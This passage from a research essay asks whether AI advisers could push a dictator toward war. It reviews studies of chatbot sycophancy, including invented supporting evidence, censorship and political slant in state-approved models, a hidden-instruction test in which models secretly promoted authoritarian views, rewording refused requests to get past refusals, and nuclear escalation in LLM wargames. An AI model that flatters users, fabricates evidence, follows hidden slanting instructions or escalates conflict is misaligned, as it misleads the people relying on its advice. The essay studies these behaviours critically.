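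Harari's scenario is a thought experiment, and he offers no evidence that any AI has done this. It also works only if the ruler has no second source he trusts. A ruler could check the algorithm against a rival security service, or against an unrelated AI system trained on different files.

False alarms would be enough for the algorithm to do a good deal of harm, even if it had no ambition and no human plotter was behind it. If a program reviewed 200 senior officials every month and wrongly accused 1 percent of them, it would make about 24 false accusations a year, and a frightened ruler might act on many of them. The errors would probably not be random, because a general who argues against the war, asks for the order in writing and calls his colleagues to see what they think behaves a lot like one who is planning a coup. Such a program could lead the ruler to remove the people most likely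 to refuse an order before giving it.

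## Do AI advisers flatter the people who consult them?

An AI adviser could also mislead a dictator simply by agreeing with him, without plotting against his ministers. There is strong evidence that ordinary chatbots flatter their users. The evidence that flattery leads people to make worse decisions is mixed, and none of it comes from national leaders.

### How training on ratings produces agreement

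A language model first learns to predict text. Companies then usually train it further by having people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second program learns from many such choices to predict which answers people will like, and the company adjusts the model until its answers score highly with this program. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) explains that this process produces sycophancy because users often approve of answers that agree with them.

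A slight preference among the people who rate the answers can become a strong tendency in the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two answers are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and that raters pick the agreeable one 55 times in 100. The usual formula turns this into a difference in score of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by

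exp(0.2 / β)

where β measures how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1 and the model used to give each answer half the time, it will now give the agreeable one about 88 percent of the time.

AI advisers can flatter people even if nobody wants them to. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by three of the same researchers, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

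### Eleven models and 2,405 people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared the answers of 11 models with people's judgements of the same situations. On average, the models affirmed what the user had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than people did. This appears to mean percentage points, since on general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time and the models about 87 percent.

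A harder test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where the forum had blamed the writer, yet the models took the writer's side 51 percent of the time. The models also approved 47 percent of the time when users described harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

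These rates leave out answers that took no clear position. On the general requests, the typical model took a clear position in only 885 of 3,027 cases, but the pattern was the same when the researchers counted the answers in other ways. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, and newer models may behave differently. The 11 models tested included versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, model families that Chinese army units have named in tenders.

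Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how approval affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels in which the forum had blamed the writer but OpenAI's GPT-4o had not, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's behaviour either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

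Participants who received approval felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 25 percent in the live chat and by 62 and 43 percent in the imagined quarrels. They were also less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour, by 10 percent in the live chat and by 28 and 21 percent in the imagined quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person, half of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the rest.

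People trusted the flattering model more, rating its competence 6 to 8 percent higher and its integrity 6 to 9 percent higher, and they were 13 percent more willing to consult it again. Participants trusted a reply less if they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Approval had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser objective, and many participants described the flattering model as fair or honest. A ruler who turned to software because it had no career to protect might also mistake a flattering model for an objective one.

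These experiments compared an approving adviser with a disapproving one, so they don't show whether people who consult a flattering model judge worse than people who consult nobody.

### Better decisions after a flattering chat

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, made that second comparison. They recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30. Participants invested money, forecast a company's earnings, estimated a tax bill or judged an economic policy. One task was economists' "dictator game", in which participants chose how much of $3 to give a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, then either decided without help or chatted for about three minutes with a model set up to resemble an ordinary chatbot.

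The chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning, and 62 percent of the considerations it raised were on the participant's side. Yet the chat brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without it, their average choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the chat reduced this gap by 0.22, or roughly a fifth. On tasks with a correct answer, it also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. These effects are modest, but 82 percent of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

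This is probably because even a one-sided adviser mentions things a person hasn't considered. A ruler who leans towards an attack already knows his reasons for it, so one remark about the state of the roads in November may affect him more than several more arguments for attacking.

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a version of the chatbot that was instructed to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Its bias towards arguments that supported their view rose from 29 to 59 points, and most of the benefit disappeared. Even this chatbot didn't push the two groups further apart than having no chat, but the gap between them was only 0.03 standard deviations smaller, which could easily be chance.

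Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that their results may not hold for questions that involve a person's identity or ego. They cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues on four divisive political issues, in which standard models did not change people's attitudes but openly sycophantic ones sometimes did. The tasks in Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment were much like working out how many trucks a division needs, and unlike judging whether a neighbouring people is really a nation or whether a ruler's life's work has failed.

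### One round of flattery, with numbers

A three-minute chat is also very different from asking the same adviser about the same war for a year. Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model of someone who talks to a chatbot for up to 100 rounds. This person draws perfectly logical conclusions from what the chatbot reports but assumes that it is impartial. With the numbers from their simulation, one round for a ruler would go like this:

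1. The ruler considers it equally likely that an attack would succeed or fail. He tells the chatbot he thinks it would succeed.

2. The chatbot finds two pieces of evidence, perhaps an intercepted call and a satellite image. Each is encouraging with probability 0.6 if the attack would succeed and 0.4 if it would fail.

3. An impartial chatbot reports one of the two at random. A flattering one reports whatever best supports his opinion, even if it has to make something up.

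4. The ruler receives an encouraging report and raises his estimate of success to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

In the earlier example, the ruler attacked once he put his chance of winning above 0.55, so a single round could be enough to start the war. A second encouraging report would raise that estimate to 0.69. Once encouraging reports outnumbered discouraging ones by 12, he would be more than 99 percent sure of winning.

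The ruler's arithmetic is correct, but he assumes the chatbot picked the report at random, when it selected one to please him. The next table shows how much evidence an encouraging report provides after he has expressed optimism.

| Type of chatbot | Chance of an encouraging report if the attack would succeed | Chance if it would fail | What the ruler should believe after one such report |
|---|---|---|---|
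| Impartial | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Flatters, but reports only true evidence | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Flatters and invents evidence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

If the attack would fail, an impartial chatbot encourages the dictator in 40 percent of rounds, and its discouraging reports eventually outweigh the encouraging ones. A flatterer that reports only true evidence still encourages him in 64 percent of rounds, because it can choose between two pieces of evidence and at least one is often favourable by chance. If he expressed optimism every time, he would wrongly become 99 percent sure of victory after about 43 rounds on average.

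Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of flattery. When the chatbot always flattered and could invent evidence, half of the simulated users became at least 99 percent sure of something false. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence made this rarer but didn't prevent it. Users who were warned that the chatbot might flatter them detected constant flattery and learned to ignore it, but a chatbot that flattered them half the time or less could still mislead some of them. A dictator who has spent years among flatterers may resemble a warned user. If so, a chatbot that flatters him only some of the time would be more dangerous to him than one that always does.

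Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, also argue that a rational person can be misled if an AI system chooses examples to fit what he already suspects. They tested this with a puzzle in which people try to discover the rule behind sets of three numbers. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6 may suspect that the numbers must be even. If the AI then offers only sets of even numbers, such as 8, 10, 12, he won't find out that 1, 2, 3 also fits the rule. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the results as evidence that AI may strengthen people's tendency to look for confirmation. A model could mislead a military staff in the same way by suggesting only wargame scenarios that suit the staff's plan.

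A longer study of real people is more reassuring about overconfidence. Over three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues studied 1,364 Americans, some of whom were assigned to discuss personal problems in 12 sessions with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. The flattering version left people no more certain of their views than the neutral one. But the model had no memory of earlier sessions and the topics varied, so the study didn't test what happens when a model repeatedly confirms the same belief.

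Flattery did affect whom people wanted to ask. Participants who had used the flattering version still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but their preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than that of participants who had used the neutral version. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to a flattering model felt more strongly that they had already discussed their problem enough. A ruler who felt that way might not consult his generals.

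### The Chinese army newspaper's warning

On 9 June 2026 the *People's Liberation Army Daily* called AI sycophancy a "severe threat" and argued that it is far more dangerous in military use than in daily life, Liu reports. Like the researchers, the newspaper blamed training methods and human feedback. It warned that models used in command, intelligence assessment and wargaming could distort assessments to support a choice already made and ignore the alternatives. Liu mentions no case of this happening in the Chinese army.

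The newspaper proposed that AI systems used for sensitive tasks should show their assumptions, the evidence against their conclusions, alternative scenarios and the level of risk. It also proposed that people review the output and check different models against one another before anyone makes a decision. Sputnik Arabic, a Russian state outlet, reported these proposals in *الجيش الصيني يحذر من خطر كارثي للذكاء الاصطناعي في العمليات العسكرية* (2026), which summarizes coverage in the South China Morning Post.

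Showing the contrary evidence is a good remedy for the problem Chandra and colleagues describe, because the ruler would then see both the intercepted call and the satellite image. Comparing models is of limited use, because two models that receive the same optimistic question may make the same mistake. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. A staff officer could learn more by asking one model twice in separate conversations, once as a supporter of the attack and once as an opponent. If the model's estimates of success consistently differed, he would know that it was adjusting them to match the views of the person asking.

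Human review has a weakness too. The reviewer has to be willing to contradict a model that has just agreed with his superior.

Other armies may face the same problem. The Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* mentions that the Dutch army is developing its own assistant, DefGPT. It also describes work by the researcher Jonathan Kwik, who recommends better design and training to deal with sycophantic military assistants.

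### From ordinary users to a dictator

None of these experiments involved heads of state. A dictator differs from the participants in several ways, some of which make flattery less dangerous to him.

Cheng and colleagues compared the models with advice columnists and strangers on the internet, who, unlike a dictator's officers, had nothing to fear from the person they were criticising. If the officers endorse nearly every plan he proposes, a model that endorses 87 percent of his plans would be more critical than they are. He may also have more to learn from a one-sided chatbot than Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did, because his subordinates have kept more from him. This assumes that the model has accurate information, which it won't have if its only source is what those subordinates wrote.

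But a dictator can have the model changed. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, one extra instruction was enough to remove most of the benefit. He could also ask for a model that challenges him, which would be easier to set up than a human critic, because a person would first have to believe that it was safe to criticise him. But people don't reliably choose to be challenged. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled versions of a model, 54.6 percent preferred the flattering one to the neutral and challenging ones. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly preferred the ordinary chatbot to the more flattering one. The two results are compatible, since the ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic and people may want only a limited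 amount of agreement.

The dictator probably wouldn't write the model's instructions himself. An aide whose career depends on the dictator's mood has good reason to add a line telling the model to make him feel confident, and no reason to mention it. The dictator might then think the model was impartial when a frightened subordinate had told it how to answer him. The political rules that some governments impose on models can also make them more likely to agree with him.

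He also has fewer people around him who would correct a mistake. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that friends and family can offer the honest disagreement that a flattering model doesn't. Xi has purged most of his top military commission, and Lim describes him as a military amateur. If a model gave such a ruler false confidence, he might order an attack before anyone questioned it.

The evidence so far suggests that a model tuned to please the ruler is more dangerous than a standard model, which flatters him mildly. A standard model might improve his judgement on practical questions, but there is much less reason to expect this on the questions he cares about most.

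### An experiment on officers

Researchers could learn more from an experiment with serving or retired staff officers. They could write a fictional border crisis in which the evidence supports a 40 percent chance that an attack would succeed. Each officer would estimate the chance of success and say what he was inclined to do. He would then decide alone or after consulting one of four advisers: a standard model, a model instructed to agree with him, a model instructed to challenge him, or a human subordinate whose pay depended on the officer's rating of him. The researchers would record his final estimate and whether he attacked, waited or asked for more reconnaissance.

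The comparison with a human subordinate matters because dictators already have flatterers. If officers came closer to 40 percent with a standard model than with the subordinate, replacing a flattering subordinate with a chatbot would be an improvement, even if the chatbot also flattered them.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of Conlon and Schwardmann's main effect, each group would need

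2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392 officers

Five groups would need nearly 2,000 officers, and few armies would provide that many. The researchers could use far fewer if each officer judged several crises with different advisers, as Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did with their tasks.

They could also ask half the officers to defend their first opinion before a panel of colleagues, so that changing their minds would be embarrassing. After each crisis, the officers could choose which model to keep for the next one. If those who had defended their opinions kept the flattering model and grew more confident in bad plans, the case for worrying about dictators would be much stronger. Retired generals differ from dictators, but many are used to having subordinates agree with them.

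## Do state-approved models and AI propaganda confirm official doctrine?

A model that has absorbed official doctrine can confirm a ruler's mistake even when he asks a neutral question, whereas a model that only flatters him needs some sign of what he believes. State-approved models, which must meet a government's political rules before or while a company offers them, are the most likely to confirm doctrine in this way. There is good evidence that state media influence models and that Chinese models avoid subjects Beijing restricts, but much less about what happens when a state-approved model advises a government.

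### How doctrine gets into a model

China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu (2026) describe the rules in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Article 4 requires AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites separatism or harms the nation's image. Article 17 requires a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before public release. In 2024, 238 services completed the registration.

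The internet regulator also checks models after release. It reported that during a 2025 campaign the AI company BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, and that other companies got better at blocking politically sensitive content.

The rules have since become more detailed. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services and took effect on 1 November 2025. A technical document that preceded it, from February 2024, required a model to refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it was not supposed to answer, but no more than 5 percent of those it was supposed to answer. A model that refused everything would have failed, so the regulators wanted models that could discuss China's history and political system in an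 approved way.

In December 2025 the regulator proposed that companies train human-like AI services on data that conform to core socialist values, as GMT8 Press (2025) reported. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, cover services that companies offer to the public.

A company can meet such duties at several points, and an army could undo the changes made at some of them much more easily than at others.

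| Where doctrine enters | What the company does | What an army's engineers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Leaves out banned sources, or uses text full of state media | Train the model further on other text, if they have it |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the finished model to give approved answers or refuse | Retrain it, though traces may remain |
| Standing instructions | Adds hidden text telling the model how to answer | Delete the text |
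| Filters | Runs a separate program that blocks questions or answers | Run the model without that program |

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the company's filters and standing instructions. Training and fine-tuning change the model's parameters, so their effects remain in every copy, though engineers can weaken them. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer political questions the original avoided. But retraining a model to discuss a neighbour's politics does not give it facts that censors kept out of its training text.

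### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan's model refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek's 36 percent and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent. None of the five American models refused more than 3 percent of the time.

Users can tell when a model refuses to answer, but they may not notice when its answer is false. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. But BaiChuan's model, which refused most often, had an inaccuracy rate of only 8 percent, within the American range.

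The gap in refusals was much smaller on less sensitive questions, so weak technology alone doesn't explain the gap. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison doesn't prove that the regulations caused the censorship. The models they compared date from 2023 and early 2025.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether the country involved affects how often models refuse political requests. It gave ten models, most of them newer, 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as drafting a statement about a policy or organising a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often models refused when the requests were in English.

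| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese model Kimi gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

The requests also varied in whether they supported or opposed the government, and in whether they sought to organise people or express an opinion. Chinese models refused 60 percent of requests to organise people and 33 percent of requests to express an opinion. They refused 54 percent of requests to organise even pro-government activities. Political scientists have found a similar pattern in Chinese censorship of social media, which is harsher on posts that could bring a crowd together than on criticism.

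But the models also refused 42 percent of requests that only criticised the government, although they could apparently distinguish criticism from mobilisation. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify such requests instead of carrying them out, the three models that never refused to classify correctly classified 95 percent of the criticism as involving no mobilisation.

Liu and colleagues conclude that these refusals could leave a ruler less informed, much as automated censorship does by deleting complaints he could have learned from. This is plausible, but the study measured refusals, not what any ruler learned. Citizens can still write complaints without a chatbot, and the company that runs it could pass refused requests to the police, who might then know more about discontent than before.

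The study has two other limits. It counted blocks by a company's filter as refusals, so it can't show how many refusals would disappear if an army ran the model itself. Two smaller open-weight models, one Chinese and one American, together refused 37 percent of requests about China and 22 percent of the others, which suggests that the models themselves learned some of this behaviour. The study also tested only requests from citizens, not requests for intelligence assessments.

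In Chinese, 23 percent of answers to political requests withheld help without openly refusing, compared with 2 percent in English. An officer who received such an answer might mistake a summary of official policy for an assessment.

### Seventeen models and one instruction

A model can avoid subjects that are sensitive for its own government without favouring authoritarian ideas in general. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models from China, Europe, Russia and the United States for three general authoritarian attitudes: submission to authority, aggression towards people whom authorities condemn, and strong attachment to traditional norms.

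Researchers tested the models with 15 psychological questionnaires developed for people, 120 invented situations that required the model to choose an action, and 1,000 realistic writing tasks on political issues. All the models agreed with a substantial share of the authoritarian statements in the questionnaires, but they endorsed authoritarian views in only about 1 to 8 percent of the realistic tasks. The models' tick-box answers to the questionnaires did not predict their behaviour in the realistic tasks at all, so the realistic tasks are probably the better guide to ordinary use.

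Country of origin did not predict which models were more authoritarian. The three that stood out were Grok 4.1 from the United States, EuroLLM from Europe and GigaChat from Russia.

Einwiller and colleagues then gave each model a standing instruction to promote authoritarian views secretly. Fifteen of the 17 gave more authoritarian answers, and many switched from disagreeing with the questionnaire statements to agreeing with them. The exceptions were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused, and the Russian YandexGPT 5 Lite, whose answers hardly changed. The researchers don't know why the instruction had so little effect on YandexGPT.

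These findings are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues because one study measured whether a model favours obedience and punishment in general, while the other tested whether it treats a petition in Beijing differently from one in Washington. A model could praise civil liberties in an essay about Saudi Arabia and still refuse to help with the Beijing petition.

Liu and colleagues' comparison of models by country was also weak. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones, but chance could easily have produced that difference, and it disappeared when the two most permissive American models were excluded. The strong result came from changing the place named in otherwise identical requests.

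*AuAu* also used only English prompts and included only two Chinese models. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) found that models' judgments of political figures did vary with the model's region and the language of the prompt. An English test could therefore miss doctrine that appears when a Chinese officer writes in Chinese.

Using a foreign model would not protect a ruler from having official doctrine repeated back to him if one of his aides wrote the model's instructions. A Chinese model could score low on tests of authoritarianism and still be unreliable about Taiwan.

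### State media in the training text

Models also pick up doctrine without any government order to their developers. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how this happens in six studies, published together in *Nature* as *State media control influences large language models*. Eddie Yang, one of the two lead authors, also ran the earlier test on censored Weibo posts.

Researchers compared a large public collection of Chinese web text with articles that the Communist Party's publicity department had scripted or an official app had distributed. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the collection, shared long passages with the official material. That was 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent.

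Researchers trained Llama 2, an open-weight American model, on more Chinese text to test the effect on its answers. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text had a smaller effect. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was a democracy, whereas the original had answered that it was an autocracy.

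Commercial models showed a similar pattern. When research assistants compared answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 without knowing the language of the prompt, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to Beijing 75 percent of the time. Across 37 countries whose languages are spoken mostly within their borders, models' answers in the local language tended to favour the government more where the press was less free. This result is a correlation, and Waight and colleagues acknowledge they can't see how companies train commercial models. But a ruler who switched to an American model and asked in his own language might still get answers that repeat some of his own propaganda.

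In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured state media on a larger scale, collecting 118 million articles from training text. State outlets supplied 0.2 percent of the Chinese web pages, compared with the 1.64 percent that Waight and colleagues found. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, whereas Waight and colleagues counted official wording wherever it appeared. Only 12 percent of the matches in the Waight study came from known government or news sites, and 12 percent of 1.64 percent is about 0.2 percent, so the figures agree quite well, although the collections were different.

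State media supply a larger share of the pages in languages with little other text online, including 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages and 7.8 percent of the Belarusian ones. Not all of these pages come from outlets that a government controls editorially. State media supply only a tiny share of the English pages, but the proportion of that share from controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. The latest jump came mainly because independent public broadcasters blocked the programs that collect web text, while controlled outlets mostly did not.

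Li and colleagues also tested retrieval, in which software looks up documents and gives them to a model along with the user's question. When the software retrieved a country's state media, the model's answers on territorial disputes moved towards that country's claims. For a military staff, retrieval may matter more than the model's original training, because an internal system would probably draw on the staff's own files.

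### From propaganda back to policy

A ruler could mistake the state's own propaganda for evidence of agreement. AI makes persuasive material easy to produce, the public repeats it, and officials and models then repeat it to the ruler. The evidence is weaker for the later steps.

AI makes propaganda cheap to produce. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) tested four small models on ordinary hardware by having them play eight political characters in 180 online discussions. The models produced 11,520 replies, mostly in character, and became more extreme when they had to answer an opponent. However, no human judged the results, and the model that scored them was a version of one of the four. Cost was also never much of an obstacle for a large state. In 2017, years before ChatGPT was released, the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated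 that the Chinese government was fabricating about 448 million social media posts a year.

There is good evidence that AI can persuade people. Olejnik summarises experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in which extra training made a small open-weight model at least as persuasive as GPT-4o in several settings. The training worked mainly by getting the model to fill the conversation with information, and it involved a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy that a dictator's propagandists might readily accept.

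It is less certain whether people then repeat what they have read. Research that Li and colleagues cite links exposure to state media with less protest, but people may stay at home because they are afraid. Most of Waight and colleagues' matches were outside known official and news sites, so official wording does spread, but people can copy an article without believing it.

Models do read propaganda back, as the studies of training text show. Officials who summarise online opinion could make the same mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 citizens post about a possible war and 3,000 support it. An agency adds 20,000 supportive posts that AI has written. Software that counts them all would report support of

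(3,000 + 20,000) / (10,000 + 20,000) = 77 percent

If the agency disclosed how many posts it had added, an analyst could subtract them and recover the true 30 percent. But suppose 2,000 opponents had seen the wave of support and decided it was safer to post in favour. Subtracting the agency's posts would then give 50 percent, because it wouldn't undo their effect on what real people posted.

No study has followed AI propaganda from its production into a leader's estimate of public opinion, so it is conjecture that a ruler would take the result for public agreement. A ruler who ordered the campaign has an obvious reason to discount any agreement it seems to produce, unless he thinks it worked.

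The idea that a model's political slant would change the numbers in an official analysis is also conjecture. *DeepSeek for healthcare* found that DeepSeek gave biased accounts of Chinese health crises, including SARS and the early handling of COVID-19, and warned that similar models might manipulate statistics on how common a disease is. But evidence that a model gives biased accounts of past events doesn't establish that it would alter statistics.

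### Would they welcome his troops?

The hypothetical ruler who wants his neighbour's border province asks a model whether the people there would welcome his soldiers. His newspapers have said for years that the province's inhabitants are his own people and that a hostile government separates them from their homeland.

His staff first uses a state-approved model connected to its own archive. Three things could push the answer the same way:

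1. The model learned about the province partly from state media, which rarely mention residents who dislike the ruler.

2. The software retrieves 20 documents from the archive. Eighteen of them repeat one statement by the foreign ministry, so they amount to a single source, but the model receives them as 18 separate texts.

3. The company has trained the model to avoid separatist opinions. An answer that the residents consider themselves a different nation may look like one.

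According to the model's output, historical ties are strong and most residents would welcome the troops. A staff officer turns this into an estimate of 80 percent.

Then the staff puts the same question to a model without the political fine-tuning. This model was trained on a wider range of text and is connected to foreign surveys, local election results and the province's newspapers. According to its answer, pro-ruler parties have never won more than a tenth of the vote there, and most people would probably resist. The officer writes down 10 percent.

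Suppose the ruler's chance of winning is 0.65 if the population welcomes him and 0.35 if it resists. With w as the probability of a welcome, his overall chance is

0.65w + 0.35(1 − w)

The state-approved model's answer gives 0.59 and the other model's gives 0.38. In the earlier example the dictator attacked above 0.55, so he would attack after consulting the first model but not after consulting the second. He needs w to be above two-thirds, and official doctrine alone could raise it that high.

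The second model could also be wrong, because the province's newspapers may exaggerate their readers' defiance and people may tell pollsters what their own government wants to hear. If the staff connected the model only to the archive, it would receive the same 18 copies of the ministry's statement and lose much of its advantage, so the choice of documents may matter as much as the choice of model.

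An accurate answer might also fail to change the decision. The *Washington Post* reported in August 2022 that a polling firm with ties to Russia's security service, the FSB, had asked Ukrainians in 2021 how they would regard a further Russian advance. Eighty-four percent said they would consider it an occupation and 2 percent a liberation. Russia invaded ten months after the poll. It is unclear whether Putin saw the figures, and an uncensored model would have helped him little if his officials had withheld its answer.

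### An uncensored model for the staff

A regime might avoid these effects on its own AI advisers by censoring only the models the public uses and keeping a better one for itself. Authoritarian governments have long done something similar with news. China's official news agency, Xinhua, writes confidential bulletins for leaders about matters its public reports leave out.

The law seems to allow the army to use an unfiltered model. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a company that publishes guides to AI rules, the 2023 Measures exempt organisations that use generative AI only internally. The technical obstacles are also modest. The army could run an open-weight model without filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Even without retraining, a determined user can often get an answer. In a separate, still preliminary test, Liu and colleagues used software to reword English requests that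 Chinese models had refused, and 74.5 percent of the requests eventually succeeded.

This reply is strong against worries about refusals, because refusals are the easiest part of doctrine to notice and remove. It is weaker against worries about slanted training text, because the staff may not know what is missing. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that engineers can't easily remove the influence of particular training material without making the model worse.

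The people who use and maintain the internal model are another obstacle. An officer who asks it whether the neighbours hate his president leaves a record of the question. The engineer who prepares the model has to decide what counts as an uncensored answer about the president's favourite theory, and may find it safer to keep the official answer. The staff could then have a model that gives uncensored answers on almost everything except the belief behind the war. The regime would have to protect these users and engineers, much as it would have to protect officers who send honest reports.

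No public evidence settles whether China's leadership or army has such a model. Procurement documents could help if they required suppliers either to remove political filters or to certify that an internal system upheld core socialist values. If the army bought foreign surveys and newspapers for training or retrieval, that would suggest it wanted more than its own government's view. The questions its inspectors used to accept or reject a system would reveal even more.

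The best evidence would come from testing the model itself, if a defector or a leak made it available. Researchers could adapt Liu and colleagues' method by describing a province in detail, including its election results, languages, incomes and past uprisings, and asking how its people would receive foreign troops. They would ask once with the real names and once with invented ones. If the model predicted resistance under the invented names and a welcome under the real ones, it would still contain the doctrine, regardless of what the regime had told its staff.

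## Does AI advice make escalation more likely?

A model could give a ruler accurate facts about a neighbouring country and still tend to recommend force. Researchers have tested for this tendency since 2024, mostly by having models play national leaders in wargames. In most of these tests the models made the decisions themselves rather than advising someone, so the results are evidence of what a model tends to propose, but not of whether a ruler would accept it.

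### Eight nations run by one model

Many later studies copy or dispute *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each game, copies of one model controlled eight invented nations for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models and three opening scenarios: neutral, invasion and cyberattack. They scored each action afterwards to measure escalation, not to decide a winner, giving −2 points for de-escalation, 4 for posturing, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike.

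All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and a few games ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Even after the neutral opening, the models other than GPT-4 seldom de-escalated, whereas people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious. Rivera and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the models learned to escalate from scholarship on international relations, which mostly studies how nations escalate.

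The study's most escalatory model was the only one not trained on human feedback, according to a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. An army with its own copy of an open-weight model could weaken such training, perhaps unintentionally, while teaching the model to stop refusing military requests. But a single model is weak evidence that this training reduces escalation, especially since that model hadn't been taught to act as an assistant either.

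*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reran the game using a model prone to escalation, with small changes that a user could make, and escalation fell substantially. The paper concludes that models are not inherently inclined either to escalate or to avoid escalation, and that developers should fit the models' advice to the user's needs, since escalation is sometimes the right choice. That is reasonable for an army under attack but more worrying if the user is a dictator who wants to take a province, because an aide could presumably make the model more escalatory just as easily.

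### What the 95 percent counted

Payne's newer study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), became known for a figure of 95 percent. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that models used nuclear weapons in that share of 21 games. Computer Weekly gave the same percentage for both nuclear strikes and "nuclear signalling", which are very different things. Both figures come from the study itself.

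Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself. Every turn, both sides chose one of 30 actions at the same time, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. They also announced their intended action, and could lie. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. At nuclear levels, a random accident sometimes pushed an action one to three steps higher.

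The table gives the share of games in which at least one side reached each level, and how often each model reached it.

| Level | Games | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 95% | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities or higher | 76% | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | Three occurrences | 0% | 7% | 14% |

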